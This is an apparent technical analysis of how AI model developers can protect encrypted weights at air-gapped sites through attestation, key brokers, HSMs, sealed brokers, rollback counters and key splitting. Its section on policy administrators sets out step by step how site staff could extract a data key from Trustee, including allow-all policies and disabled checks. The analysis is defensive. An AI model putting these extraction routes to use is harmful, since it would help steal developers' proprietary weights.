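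Saving the private key to disk would let a restarted machine open the old reply. It would also let the site operator copy the key and the reply and restart the model from them indefinitely, even after the developer began refusing requests. The nonce and the temporary key are meant to prevent this replay attack.

Microsoft's PlayReady system, which protects films and other media, faces the same choice. A player puts a random number in each licence request, and if the licence is meant to stay only in memory, the player rejects any reply that doesn't contain that number. According to Microsoft's *License Nonce*, this stops an attacker from replaying such a licence for indefinite viewing. For licences that the player stores permanently, the number instead stops an attacker from filling the device's storage with repeated replies. It doesn't limit how often the player may use a stored licence.

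Some sites do not allow any files to leave. LicenseSpring's *Air gapped license validation now available* describes a commercial product for such sites, in which the customer activates ordinary software by exchanging codes with the seller. This method doesn't work for a GPU server, because the server's attestation evidence would run to more than 100,000 characters, and a shorter code couldn't contain the signatures that the developer has to check.

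### When messages can only come in

If a site's only link is an inbound one-way device, the machine there can't answer a challenge, so the developer has to issue keys in advance to machines it already knows.

The developer would examine each machine once, either before the site cuts its outward link or through a single hand-carried exchange. During this enrolment, the virtual machine creates a long-lived key pair. It stores the private key on disk, encrypted under a key that the processor can derive again only for the same image on the same chip. AMD's processors can do this. From then on, the developer encrypts each new data key with that machine's public key and sends it in. The developer never learns whether a key arrived, so it has to send each one several times.

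In this arrangement, the developer knows only what the machine was like at enrolment, and it relies on the chip to withhold the stored key from any other software. Refusing to send keys also becomes less effective. The site can't open the next version of the model without a new key, but it can keep restarting the current version from files it already has. Only an expiry date enforced by the site's own hardware would prevent that.

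Birkholz and colleagues describe a "uni-directional" form of attestation in which a third party regularly sends signed timestamps to both the machine and the verifier, which removes the need for a challenge. The machine still has to send its evidence to the verifier, and the link can't carry that evidence out of the site. The method could work with a verifier inside the site, but the developer would then no longer do the checking.

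### Outages

When a site needs outside contact to restart a model, ordinary maintenance can take the model offline for days. NVIDIA's list of events that operators must prepare for includes host reboots, virtual-machine restarts and GPU resets. If a server restarts six times a year and each hand-carried exchange takes three days, its model is unavailable for 18 days, or about 5 percent of the year. If the broker itself fails, no customer can restart a model. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of authorisation keys in several places, because losing the keys permanently would disable every chip that depends on them. A developer's data keys need the same kind of backup.

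Spare machines solve part of this. If two servers hold the key in memory, staff can restart one while the other serves the model, so service continues during the three days the courier takes. But the second server has no backup during that time, and a site-wide power failure stops both. Storms and attacks that cut the power often cut the link too, so the site may lose its keys just when it can't request new ones. A running server could pass its key to a restarted server after checking the restarted server's evidence, but it would then be acting as a key broker inside the site.

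Renewing a lease early protects a site against a lost link. A ship that renews a 30-day lease every day always has at least 29 days left, while one that waits until the last day may have only hours. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices. Neither measure helps after a restart, because the chip's allowance in Petrie's design returns to zero whenever the power comes on, and a virtual machine loses its key however much of the lease remains.

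An agreed grace period can cover restarts, but only if some usable form of the key stays at the site through a power cut. The operator can then replay that key until the grace period ends, and the end date is only as reliable as the site's clock. The grace period also extends how long a model could run after the developer decided to stop it, to as much as 37 days with a 30-day lease and a 7-day grace period.

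### Contact intervals that cloud providers publish

No model developer appears to have published how often a site holding its encrypted weights must make contact. That includes SpaceXAI and the speech-recognition company Deepgram, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names as users of this technology on customers' premises. NVIDIA's reference architecture doesn't set an interval either. The closest public guide is the documentation for the cloud systems that Google and Microsoft install at customers' sites, including Google's *Survivability mode* and Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*.

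| System | Longest time without contact | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud connected | 7 days | Google no longer guarantees support |
| Azure Local, standard version | 30 days | Existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer can't create new ones |
| Kubernetes clusters on Azure Local (Microsoft) | 30 days | Certificates expire, and the customer may have to delete and rebuild the cluster |
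| Servers managed through Azure Arc (Microsoft) | 45 to 90 days | The server's identity expires and its management agent can't connect |
| Azure Local, disconnected version | Until the licence needs renewal | The customer sends registration data to renew |
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped (Google) | No limit | Not applicable |

Customers of the connected products already accept contact every 7 to 30 days, so a developer's requirement of monthly contact would not be unusual. Limits on restarts are harder to accept, and Google's rule is the closest match to a developer-run broker. If a machine reboots while the site is offline, it can't rejoin its cluster until the link returns, because it can't refresh its authentication key. Customers can ask for a grace period, which Google sets to zero by default and limits to 7 days.

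The two companies have different stakes from a model developer. Their intervals mainly keep management, support and billing in order, and a customer that exceeds them doesn't gain a secret worth stealing. Both companies sell separate products for permanently disconnected sites instead of extending the interval. Google also tells customers of its software-only version not to treat disconnection as normal operation.

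According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, a customer that wants to operate disconnected must demonstrate a business need and get Microsoft's written approval, which can take up to 10 business days. In this case, the provider exercises control through approval and licensing before installation and doesn't rely on frequent contact.

### What the evidence reveals

Evidence identifies individual chips and lists their firmware versions. A developer that receives it at every start can count a site's machines, see which ones lack security updates, and record when each one restarts. For a classified site, that could give the developer an inventory of hardware and known weaknesses, with hints about when operations change.

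Encrypting the evidence hides it from couriers and networks but not from the developer. To limit what the developer learns, Birkholz and colleagues allow a machine to prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, and to obscure or withhold some claims. With group identity, however, the developer can't refuse one suspect server without refusing the whole group. The chips must also support group identity, and the AMD and NVIDIA certificates described earlier belong to individual devices.

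Organisational measures seem more practical. The developer could run its broker in a cleared facility, with cleared staff, on a network that the customer already allows its evidence to reach. If the developer or server maker recorded the chips before delivery, the evidence would also reveal less new information, though it would still disclose firmware levels and restart times. These measures don't help a site whose rules forbid any export of such data, and the developer can't make a decision for each start there.

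### The off switch

A developer that can refuse renewal can shut the model off, whether or not it intends to. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how seriously a military customer may take that possibility. After the two disagreed over the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons and possible surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is running in classified military networks.

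An Anthropic executive, Ramasamy, had already denied in a court declaration that the company keeps a back door or a remote "kill switch". According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Ramasamy added that Anthropic can supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also claims it has no visibility into the deployed model.

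Anthropic made these statements about its own product in litigation, and the lack of a switch didn't prevent the designation. But a developer that ran the key broker could not honestly make the same defence, because it could disable the model at the next restart by not releasing the key.

Customers abroad also have to consider that the developer's government could order the company to stop renewing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes this kind of control for hardware, through a firmware update that would disable AI chips that lack an up-to-date licence from a regulator. If the developer runs the broker, a government could get a similar effect for that company's models without changing any chips.

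A long lease makes a refusal by the developer less disruptive. If the developer can't cancel a 90-day lease early, the customer has up to 90 days after a refusal to find a replacement, provided that no machine restarts in that time. A contract can also list the permitted grounds for refusal and require notice, although a government order may override these terms.

Control of the key could also be divided. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in issuing a licence, so that a thief can't issue one with a single stolen key. A customer could use the same method to limit the developer's control. If any two of the developer, the customer and an independent agent could release the data key, the customer and the agent could overrule the developer. That would remove the off switch, but also the final say over each release that made developer control attractive. If the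 developer's consent remains compulsory, the customer still depends on it at every restart. A commercial customer with regular contact may accept that risk in return for a better model, but a military customer that must keep working through a dispute with its supplier probably can't.

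## The site operator runs the key broker

A site can hold the data key itself instead of asking the developer for it at every start. The verifier, the broker and the key store are then all inside the site's security boundary. The developer provides the data key once, when it delivers the model, and the operator's staff control every release after that.

### The case for local control

Some sites have to keep working when every outside link has failed. If the operator runs the key broker on site, a restart takes minutes rather than the days it would take by courier, even after a site-wide power failure. The developer also loses the ability to shut the model off, and no attestation evidence has to leave the site.

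Accreditation also favors having the site operator run the broker. A classified system can't start work until an official has reviewed it and formally accepted its risks. If the broker were at the developer's office, the official couldn't inspect that part of the system, and outsiders could switch it off. Shaik (2026) writes in *Fortanix Confidential AI for Air-Gapped Defense AI* that classified networks don't permit external dependencies and that key management is one of the most closely examined parts of an accreditation. Fortanix has a commercial interest in this point because it sells key management for such networks, but its customers' rules exist independently of its products.

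The operator of a classified site is already responsible for its security. An intelligence agency may store material whose loss could lead to deaths, and it has guards, vetted staff and long experience in handling cryptographic keys. It also has reason to keep the weights from a rival state, which could study a stolen copy for weaknesses in a system the agency relies on. A developer would struggle to argue that its own offices are better defended against spies, though it may doubt the agency's intentions towards the weights.

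### Verifier, broker and hardware security module on site

Red Hat tells customers to run Trustee on a separate cluster from the workloads. At an air-gapped site, both clusters would be in the same building, and staff would install Trustee from the local mirror described earlier. A careful site would add a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them.

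The developer's key could enter the site as follows:

1. The HSM creates a key pair and exports the public key, with a certificate from its manufacturer that shows the private key is inside a genuine module.
2. The developer checks the certificate, encrypts the data key with that public key, and sends the result along with the encrypted weights.
3. The HSM decrypts the data key internally and from then on refuses to output it in readable form.
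4. When a model starts, the local verifier checks the evidence and the broker applies the release policy. The broker then asks the HSM to encrypt the data key to the virtual machine's temporary public key.

The developer has no part in the fourth step, and the HSM doesn't check the evidence in this design. The HSM protects the key against theft from storage, but it will encrypt the key for any machine that the broker specifies in an authenticated request.

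Several products let customers run the broker themselves. One is Red Hat's build of Trustee. Another is Anjuna's policy manager, which runs on bare-metal servers as a plugin to HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys. Fortanix makes the most specific offer to air-gapped defence sites.

### What Fortanix offers

According to Shaik, Fortanix's verifier has offline modes that don't need the chip vendors' attestation services. The company's Data Security Manager generates, stores and releases keys inside the classified network. The verifier checks processor and GPU evidence together, for Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP machines with NVIDIA Hopper or Blackwell GPUs.

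These claims come from a seller. Shaik doesn't explain how the offline mode obtains the revocation status of NVIDIA's certificates, which is the hardest item for an air-gapped site to import. The article cites no independent test of the offline mode and names no accredited site that uses it.

The claim about certification is easier to check. Fortanix (2019) announced that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had certified Data Security Manager at Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Shaik still cited that certification in July 2026, shortly before it was due to lapse. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* says that all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move on 21 September 2026 to a historical list of modules that federal agencies should not include. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from a project that tracks security certifications, shows Fortanix's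 appliance in the queue for the successor standard, FIPS 140-3, from April 2026 and still at the comment stage in October. A buyer who needs a current certificate should therefore ask Fortanix for its number and status. Neither standard covers offline attestation or the rules on who may edit the release policy, which matter most here.

Shaik's article assumes the attacker is a compromised insider or an unauthorised contractor, and its example of a model worth protecting is one fine-tuned for defence work. If the agency owns that model outright, it should run the broker, because the secret is its own. Shaik also says the protection holds whether or not the attacker has physical access, but NVIDIA treats physical attacks on the same GPUs as out of scope.

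When an agency fine-tunes a developer's proprietary model, the resulting file has two owners. The new weights reflect classified training data, so the agency won't let an outsider hold the key. But the new weights also differ only slightly from the developer's original, so an agency that can read them has most of what the developer wanted to protect. The agency and the developer can avoid this conflict if the agency trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each party then encrypts its own file, and only the confidential virtual machine combines them.

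### Whose broker it is

Trustee's documentation assumes that the broker works for whoever owns the secret. The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Trusted Components for Attestation and Secret Management*, says that Trustee "typically operates on behalf of the guest owner", where the guest is the confidential virtual machine. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* recommends running it in a trusted environment because checking machines and releasing secrets are sensitive tasks. In its version 1.10 guide, Red Hat told customers not to deploy Trustee on a cloud provider.

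The advice to install Trustee in a trusted environment fits a customer who rents servers and wants to hide data from the cloud company. With proprietary weights, the developer owns the secret and the site operator owns the servers. An operator who follows the advice therefore puts the key broker in an environment that the developer distrusts.

The cloud operator kvant shows how much depends on this choice. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) imagines an administrator with full control of a cluster who tries to read a confidential workload:

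- The administrator tries to run a command inside the virtual machine, but a policy inside the machine refuses it.
- Editing that policy changes the machine's measurement, so Trustee withholds the secrets.
- A substituted software image fails a signature check inside the virtual machine.
- Intercepted network traffic remains encrypted until it reaches protected memory.

kvant names Trustee as the one component that could undo all of these defences. It therefore runs Trustee on IBM mainframe hardware that, according to kvant, its own administrators can't see into. At a site that runs its own broker, some of the operator's administrators have control over Trustee from the start.

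### How a policy administrator gets the key

Suppose an administrator at the site has the right to edit Trustee's reference values and can start virtual machines. The encrypted weights are on a local disk. The administrator can then obtain a readable copy without attacking any chip:

1. The administrator builds a small virtual machine that requests the data key and writes it to a file. It needs only an attestation client, so the developer's image isn't required.
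2. The administrator starts it once on one of the site's genuine servers and reads its launch digest from the processor's report.
3. The administrator adds that digest to the list of approved values. In version 1.12, according to Red Hat's *Configure*, Trustee picks up new values automatically, within minutes and without a restart.
4. The virtual machine requests the key. The processor signs a truthful report, the certificates are valid, and the digest is on the list, so the broker releases the key.
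5. The administrator decrypts the weights on any computer and deletes the extra digest from the list.

Every component worked correctly. The processor proved exactly which software was running, and the site's own policy approved that software. An HSM would not have helped, because the request came from the legitimate broker. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* therefore excludes this attack.

Other routes need even less work:

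| What the administrator does | What it takes | What can then receive the key | Does an HSM prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the data key from Trustee's storage | Administrator rights on Trustee's cluster | Any computer | Yes |
| Sets the release policy to allow everything | Trustee's administration key, or the right to edit one file | Any computer | No |
| Disables a check in the attestation policy | The same | A genuine confidential virtual machine with unapproved software | No |
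| Signs a false attestation result | The verifier's signing key | Any computer | No |

The first route exists because Red Hat's procedure stores secrets as ordinary records in the cluster's database. *Configure the Trustee operator*, a confidential-devhub workshop on the product, includes a one-line command that prints a certificate from such a record. An administrator could use the same command to print a data key.

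Confidential Containers' *Policies* gives the command for the second route, which replaces the release policy with a built-in one called "allow-all". Anyone with Trustee's administration key can run it. Trustee's client tool can generate fake evidence for testing, and the broker would accept that evidence under the new policy, so the administrator could use a laptop to request the key to the model weights.

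The third route can take as little as a one-character edit. In version 1.11 of a sample attestation policy from Red Hat, four comparisons for Intel machines have no effect because each line starts with a comment mark. One of them would check the hash of the virtual machine's firmware. A reviewer who skims the file could easily miss that this check is off.

### Trustee's release defaults

An administrator may not have to change anything, because several of the published policies already release keys too freely for model weights.

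| Policy | Who can get a key |
|---|---|
| Red Hat 1.10, sample | Machines whose processor evidence the verifier grades "affirming" |
| Red Hat 1.11, sample | Everyone |
| Red Hat 1.12, Permissive profile | Everyone |
| Red Hat 1.12, Restricted profile | Those who satisfy "specific access controls" |
| Upstream Trustee, default | Any genuine TEE, whatever software it runs |
| Upstream Trustee, built-in "affirming" option | Machines whose processor evidence the verifier grades "affirming" |

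"Affirming" is the best of the four grades that Trustee's verifier can give. The sample release policy in version 1.11 still contains the rule requiring it, but the default above that rule changed from refusal to approval, so the rule no longer has any effect. Red Hat tightened other sample settings in the same version, such as the protection of the broker's administration interface, so the looser release policy may be an oversight.

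In version 1.12, Red Hat addressed the problem by providing separate profiles for testing and production. It intends Permissive for development and Restricted for production, and its worked example uses Restricted. The Restricted profile also requires encrypted connections and a signature check on each attestation result. An administrator selects the profile with one word in a configuration file and can edit the generated policies afterwards. The guide describes the generated release policy only in general terms, so a developer would still have to read the policy itself.

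Trustee's upstream default policy is less strict than it looks. Trustee rejects requests without valid TEE evidence, as NVIDIA says, but Confidential Containers warns that the default policy guarantees nothing about the state of the software. A site operator could start its own virtual machine on a genuine AMD server and receive the key without changing the policy. Even the "affirming" option checks only the processor. For model weights, the developer would also want a rule for the GPU, or an image that won't load the model onto a GPU outside confidential mode.

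A developer can inspect the broker's policy before sending the key, and NVIDIA suggests outside audits for high-assurance deployments. But an inspection shows only how the broker was configured that day, and the site's administrator can change the settings later unless the design allows only the developer to change them.

### Controls on the site's own staff

Defenders of local control can reply that no serious site gives one person all these powers. Banks and military units already protect keys with separated duties, two-person approval, audit logs and vetted staff. Each of these controls works against some adversaries and not others:

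| Adversary | Separated duties | Two-person approval | Audit log | Cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with one platform administrator's account | Stop the attack | Adds little | May reveal the attempt | No effect |
| Policy administrator acting alone | Withhold the encrypted weights | Stops the attack | Reveals it afterwards | Less likely to try |
| Platform and policy administrators acting together | No effect | Stops the attack if the second approver is honest | Reveals it afterwards | Less likely to try |
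| The site's management | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Under NVIDIA's division of roles, the platform operator gets no keys and the key-release authority doesn't normally run the servers. A policy administrator who obtains the key still needs the encrypted weights, which are on the platform team's disks. This barrier is weak in practice because staff tend to treat encrypted files as harmless and copy them freely for backups.

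The separation also has to cover everything Trustee depends on. If the platform team manages the servers, storage or login accounts of Trustee's cluster, its members can give themselves the policy administrator's rights. kvant points out that a verifier is only as secure as the system it runs on, and proposes running Trustee on confidential hardware. This keeps platform staff out of Trustee's memory, but it doesn't control the person who legitimately updates the reference values. A small site may not be able to separate duties at all. On a research ship with two technicians, for example, both need access to the servers because each has to cover while the other sleeps.

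**Two-person approval.** Requiring two people to approve every change to the policy or the reference values stops a single dishonest administrator from approving a rogue image. Trustee's documented commands need only one key holder, so the site has to add this requirement itself. It could split the administration key between two officers, or accept changes only through a system that requires two approvals. Neither method works if someone keeps full administrator rights on the cluster for emergencies and can edit the files directly.

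A stricter version requires two officers to approve each key release. Shaik allows for a human reviewer who checks the evidence before a key goes out. Eight servers that each restart six times a year would need 48 approvals a year, which is manageable, but two officers must be on call at night in case a server fails. The officers also need a developer-signed list of approved digests, printed or stored where Trustee's administrators can't change it. Without that list, they would compare the evidence with values that the attacker may have edited.

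**Audit.** A log of policy changes and key releases would record the extra digest and the unusual request, but it can't bring back the weights, since the whole theft may take less than an hour. The log deters employees who expect to be caught and punished, but a foreign intruder who uses a stolen account has less to fear. The log must go to a system that the policy administrator can't edit. NVIDIA assigns the release audit to the key-release authority, but a site should assign it to someone else, because that authority has the most power over the keys and would be keeping the record of its own actions.

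Background checks for security clearances make it less likely that the site employs someone who works for a rival state or could be blackmailed by one. Cleared staff also face heavy penalties for theft. But clearance doesn't stop malware from using a cleared person's account, and it doesn't measure loyalty to a private company. An employee whose agency orders them to copy the weights can obey and remain in good standing.

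That limit applies to all four controls, because the policy administrator, the second approver and the auditor all work for the same organisation. Suppose an agency falls out with its supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and wants to keep using or modifying the model after the contract ends. Its director can order two officers to approve a new measurement and can tell the auditor that the change is authorised. The developer's only remedy would be a legal claim against a government customer, which may classify what it did, and the developer may never learn of it.

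## A key broker on site that obeys only the developer

A sealed broker prevents the operator's management from changing the key release rules. It runs in the operator's server room and releases keys there, but it accepts a new policy only if the developer has signed it. Even if a director orders two officers to approve a rogue image, they cannot do so.

The operator keeps the main benefits of local control, including restarts without an outside link. It also has some control over policy changes, because a new policy takes effect only after the operator's staff import it.

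Cirrascale, a cloud company, already offers Google's Gemini for fully air-gapped sites. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the product as a Dell-built appliance with eight NVIDIA GPUs. According to the headline, the model vanishes when someone pulls the plug. When the power returns, such an appliance has to get its key from a device on site or from a courier.

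*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes PALÆMON, a broker built for a similar case. A software company had licensed a machine-learning engine to a customer, who first ran it on their own air-gapped computers. The company wanted to hide its code and limit how many models the customer could train. PALÆMON runs inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, so an untrusted party can operate it. It has no settings that could weaken its protection of secrets, so a client can tell which rules it will apply by checking the measurement of its code.

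### Installing and restarting the broker

The developer has to do its checking before the site cuts the link:

1. The developer builds a broker image that contains its own public key for checking policies and has no administrator login.
2. The site starts the image on a server with a TEE. The broker creates a key pair in protected memory and includes a hash of the public key in its evidence.
3. The developer checks the evidence, then encrypts the data key to the broker's public key and sends it with the first signed policy.
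4. The broker seals the data key and the policy (encrypts them so that only the same image on the same chip can read them) and writes the result to disk.
5. Staff restart the broker and a model as a test, and then close the link.

The developer should send an employee to the site to read the chip's identifier directly at the server and list it in the policy. *The manifest*, part of Edgeless Systems' documentation for its confidential-computing product Contrast, warns against reading the identifier over a remote connection, because the connection may lead to a different machine that an attacker can physically access.

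The processor's measurement must include the developer's public key. According to Red Hat, a configuration file in the cluster specifies where an ordinary installation of Trustee finds the administrator's public key and the policies, so anyone who can edit that file can choose who controls the broker. kvant protects its workloads' start-up settings by including their hash in the evidence, and a developer could protect Trustee's settings the same way by running Trustee in a confidential container.

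Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, comes closer to a sealed broker. Its Coordinator, which checks workloads and issues their secrets, runs in a confidential container in the customer's own cluster. The developer attests the Coordinator and then loads a manifest, a file of rules that also lists the keys authorized to change them. The holder of any listed key can replace the rules, so a developer that wants sole control must list only its own. The strictest option is to disable updates permanently, but the developer then can't correct a mistake or approve a new image.

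Contrast's Coordinator keeps its secrets in memory, so after a restart it must get them from another running copy or from a person. According to Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*, whoever holds the recovery key can also decrypt data that workloads encrypted with the Coordinator's secrets. If the site holds the key, the site operator can read whatever the Coordinator was protecting. If the developer holds it, recovering from a site-wide power failure again means waiting for a courier. Sealing the secrets to the chip, as PALÆMON does, avoids both problems.

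### Signed policies and the old-disk attack

PALÆMON requests approval over the network for each policy change, which can't work at an air-gapped site. The developer can sign a file instead. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* describes signed updates, where the owner can sign a change on its own premises and someone else can deliver the signature to the Coordinator.

Each signed policy needs a version number, and the broker should refuse any policy whose number isn't higher than the current one. Otherwise the site operator could reload an old policy that still approves a flawed image. But the broker has to store the current number on a disk that the operator controls.

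Suppose policy 7 approves an image with a bug that leaks memory, and policy 8 withdraws that approval. Before importing policy 8, staff copy the broker's disk. Later they stop the broker, restore the old copy and restart it. The processor decrypts the old state because the chip and the image are the right ones. The broker then applies policy 7, with no record of policy 8.

To detect this, the broker needs a record that the operator can't restore along with the disk. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training models on private data inside TEEs, continues only if the hash of its stored history matches a value held elsewhere. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) similarly concludes that small devices need either memory that resists rollback or a monotonic counter, which can only increase.

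PALÆMON compares a version number *v* in its database with a hardware counter *c*. Suppose both are 41 at start-up. PALÆMON raises *c* to 42 before it accepts any request and raises *v* to 42 only during an orderly shutdown. If the operator restores an older database, *v* is lower than *c* and PALÆMON won't start. A power cut also prevents a restart, because it leaves *v* at 41. Gregor and colleagues accept this and treat every crash as an attack, because they assume that the host has backup power and that another copy can take over. An air-gapped site that loses all power can't rely on either.

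PALÆMON works this way because it tracks file changes that may come many times a second, while the SGX counter allows at most 20 increments a second and wears out with use. A key broker's policy may change only once a month, so its counter can hold the policy number. To import policy 8, the broker writes it to disk and then raises the counter from 7 to 8. If the power fails between these steps, the disk is one ahead of the counter, and the broker completes the update when it restarts, so a crash no longer locks anyone out. A disk that is behind the counter must be an old copy, and the broker refuses it.

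A broker in a confidential virtual machine has to use a counter in another device, such as an HSM. The operator controls the connection between them, so the counter's reply must be signed and include a nonce from the broker.

The site also needs more than one broker, because keys sealed to a chip are lost if it fails. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* recommends at least three copies, so that a restarted copy can attest to a running one and recover from it. But an operator could disconnect one copy, leave it on policy 7 and direct new virtual machines to it, so every copy should check the shared counter before each key release.

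Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, can identify the expected state by hash instead of by number. An update normally overwrites the existing rules. With an extra option, the Coordinator accepts an update only if its own history matches the hash the sender expects. This prevents two administrators from overwriting each other's work. It works less well when couriers deliver the updates, because a site that loses one disk can't load the next update. With rising numbers, the site could skip from policy 8 to policy 10.

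Neither method can force the site to import policy 8. The developer can do that only by giving policy 7 an expiry date, which requires a clock that the site can't set back.

### TEE or hardware security module

A broker in a TEE can run ordinary software, so it can check evidence from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA itself. Its weakness is that it relies on the same kind of hardware as the machines it checks. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists an attack called TEE.Fail that extracts attestation keys with equipment costing about $1,000.

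An on-site broker adds less risk than it seems to for a model that is already running, because an attacker who can break the serving machine's TEE can take the weights from there. The added risk comes from keys the broker stores for models that aren't running yet, so the developer should send each key only when the site needs it. The broker could also run on hardware from a different company than the serving machines' chips, as kvant's does. A flaw in AMD's chips would then not expose the stored keys directly, but an attacker could still use a broken AMD chip to forge evidence and request a key.

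An HSM resists physical attack better, but a standard one handles only keys and permissions and can't interpret a GPU's attestation report. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) shows that the usual interface lets an owner require that a key leave the HSM only when wrapped under another key marked as trusted. Only the HSM's security officer can apply that mark. A virtual machine creates a new temporary key at every start, so the officer, who works for the operator at a customer's site, would have to mark each one as trusted.

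Most designs therefore put a verifier in front of the key store, which relies on the verifier's signed result for a given public key. Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024) compares these results with a policy and connects to an ordinary key-management system. Fortanix's *Securing enterprise applications and AI pipelines with attestation gated secure key release* describes a version in which the verifier checks the processor and GPU reports and issues one certificate for both, and key release depends on that certificate.

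This makes the verifier the weak point. Suppose it runs on an ordinary server and an administrator copies its signing key. The administrator can then create a key pair on a laptop and sign a statement that the laptop passed attestation. The HSM accepts the valid signature and wraps the data key to the laptop's public key. The attack doesn't require tampering with the HSM, and it only has to work once, because the data key decrypts every copy of those weights.

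The developer can stop an administrator from copying the verifier's signing key by running the verifier in a TEE. The verifier creates the key in protected memory, the developer certifies it during installation, and the HSM accepts only that key. But the decision to release a key then depends on a TEE again, so the HSM's better physical protection doesn't make that decision any safer.

| | Broker in a TEE | HSM with verifier on an ordinary server | HSM with verifier in a TEE |
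|---|---|---|---|
| What checks GPU evidence | The broker | The verifier | The verifier |
| How an attacker gets the data key | Breaks a TEE | Copies the verifier's signing key | Breaks a TEE |
| If the server fails | The sealed keys are lost unless another copy exists | The HSM keeps the keys | The HSM keeps the keys, but a new verifier needs the developer's certificate |
| Where the counter is | In a separate device | In the HSM, if it offers one | In the HSM, if it offers one |

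An HSM with a verifier in a TEE suits an air-gapped site best, provided the developer certifies a spare verifier before the link closes. Some HSM makers let customers run their own code inside the device. A developer could move the whole evidence check there, but would have to write and maintain software for each chip vendor's format. NVIDIA's open-source reference design includes Trustee but omits the key vault, because that part needs a hardware-backed product, which NVIDIA leaves the buyer to choose.

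### Splitting the key

The developer and the site can also split control of the data key. In the simplest scheme, each holds a random share, and combining the two shares bit by bit with XOR produces the key. The developer's share is in the sealed broker, and the site's is in its own HSM. A thief who steals only the broker can't reconstruct the key, and the model can't start without the site's consent. But if either share is lost, the key can't be recovered.

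A threshold scheme tolerates a loss. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of three custodians can rebuild the key and one alone learns nothing about it. Shamir's secret sharing, the standard method, hides the key *K* in a straight line:

share(x) = K + a·x (mod p)

Here *a* is a random number, *p* is a prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by *p*. Two points determine the line, and one point fits every possible *K*. Real keys use numbers about 77 digits long, but small ones work the same way. With *K* = 42, *a* = 17 and *p* = 97, the shares are:

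- 59 for the developer's sealed broker (x = 1)
- 76 for the site's HSM (x = 2)
- 93 for an escrow company whose officer is stationed at the site (x = 3)

At a normal start, the virtual machine sends its evidence to the broker and to the site's custodian. Each checks the evidence and encrypts its share to the machine's temporary public key. The virtual machine subtracts 59 from 76 to get *a* = 17, then subtracts 17 from 59 to get the key, 42. The key exists in readable form only inside protected memory, and the escrow officer isn't needed.

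If the server with the sealed broker burns out, the site and the escrow officer provide 76 and 93. The difference is again 17, and 76 minus twice 17 is 42, so the model restarts without the developer. Later the custodians can replace the lost share without changing the key or re-encrypting the weights. With *a* = 30, the new shares are 72, 5 and 35. An old share no longer works with a new one, but two old shares still give 42, so the site and the escrow company must delete their old ones. Sui's *Key server committee ops* describes how the blockchain's operators do something similar with a committee of key servers, whose members can change while the public key stays the same.

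The same arithmetic makes collusion possible. If the site's management persuades or orders the escrow officer to cooperate, they can combine 76 and 93 on a laptop and read the weights without sending a request to the developer's broker.

The escrow company can make collusion harder by keeping its share in a sealed device that checks evidence against the developer's signed policy, so that the company's officer can't simply decide to hand over the share. The device needs its own verifier, because custodians who all rely on one verifier will all accept the same false result. At an air-gapped site, every share used in a normal start is within the operator's physical reach, so splitting the key protects it less than it would if the shares were held in distant offices.

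A developer that cares most about secrecy should keep a veto, which PALÆMON allows for chosen members of its policy board. If the key is split, a veto requires every valid combination of shares to include the developer's. The main reason to let the other custodians act without the developer is hardware failure, and two or three copies of the sealed broker can protect against that instead.

Thresholds are more useful for the developer's signing key, which can change the rules at every site. A thief who had this key and worked with one customer could approve a program that copies the weights. Gregor and colleagues' general rule is to require *f* + 1 approvals if at most *f* of the people involved are dishonest or careless, so that at least one reliable person has agreed. If a developer has five signing officers and fears that two might be compromised, it should require three signatures. The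 officers work at connected offices, so requiring more signatures doesn't slow the site's restart.

### Repairs and updates while nobody can be reached

NVIDIA's emergency access lets staff relaunch a virtual machine, but it doesn't give them a login that bypasses the developer's controls. It also doesn't give them keys for a changed measurement until someone registers that measurement. With a sealed broker, only the developer can register it, so how difficult a repair is depends on what the developer approved before the link closed.

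Replacing a failed server is easy if the spare is identical, its chip is on the policy's list, and its vendor certificate is already on site. A newer server model can fail attestation even if its chip is listed, because the measurement includes the virtual processor type. The site should therefore buy spares with the original servers and have the developer's employee record them during installation.

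Whether a firmware fix needs the developer's approval depends on how the policy describes firmware. Contrast sets minimum versions for AMD firmware, so a newer version passes without a new policy. For Intel, it lists the exact hash of the TDX module, the software that creates confidential virtual machines, so even a security fix to that module needs the developer's approval. AMD also lets staff undo a firmware update until they commit it, so they can first try the fix on one server and check that the broker still releases keys.

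NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve the approved values of the previous software image in case the new one fails, but a broker that accepts only rising policy version numbers won't return to the previous policy. The developer can resolve this conflict by listing both images in, for example, policy 9 and removing the old one in policy 10. If the new image crashes while policy 9 is in force, the site can restart the old one.

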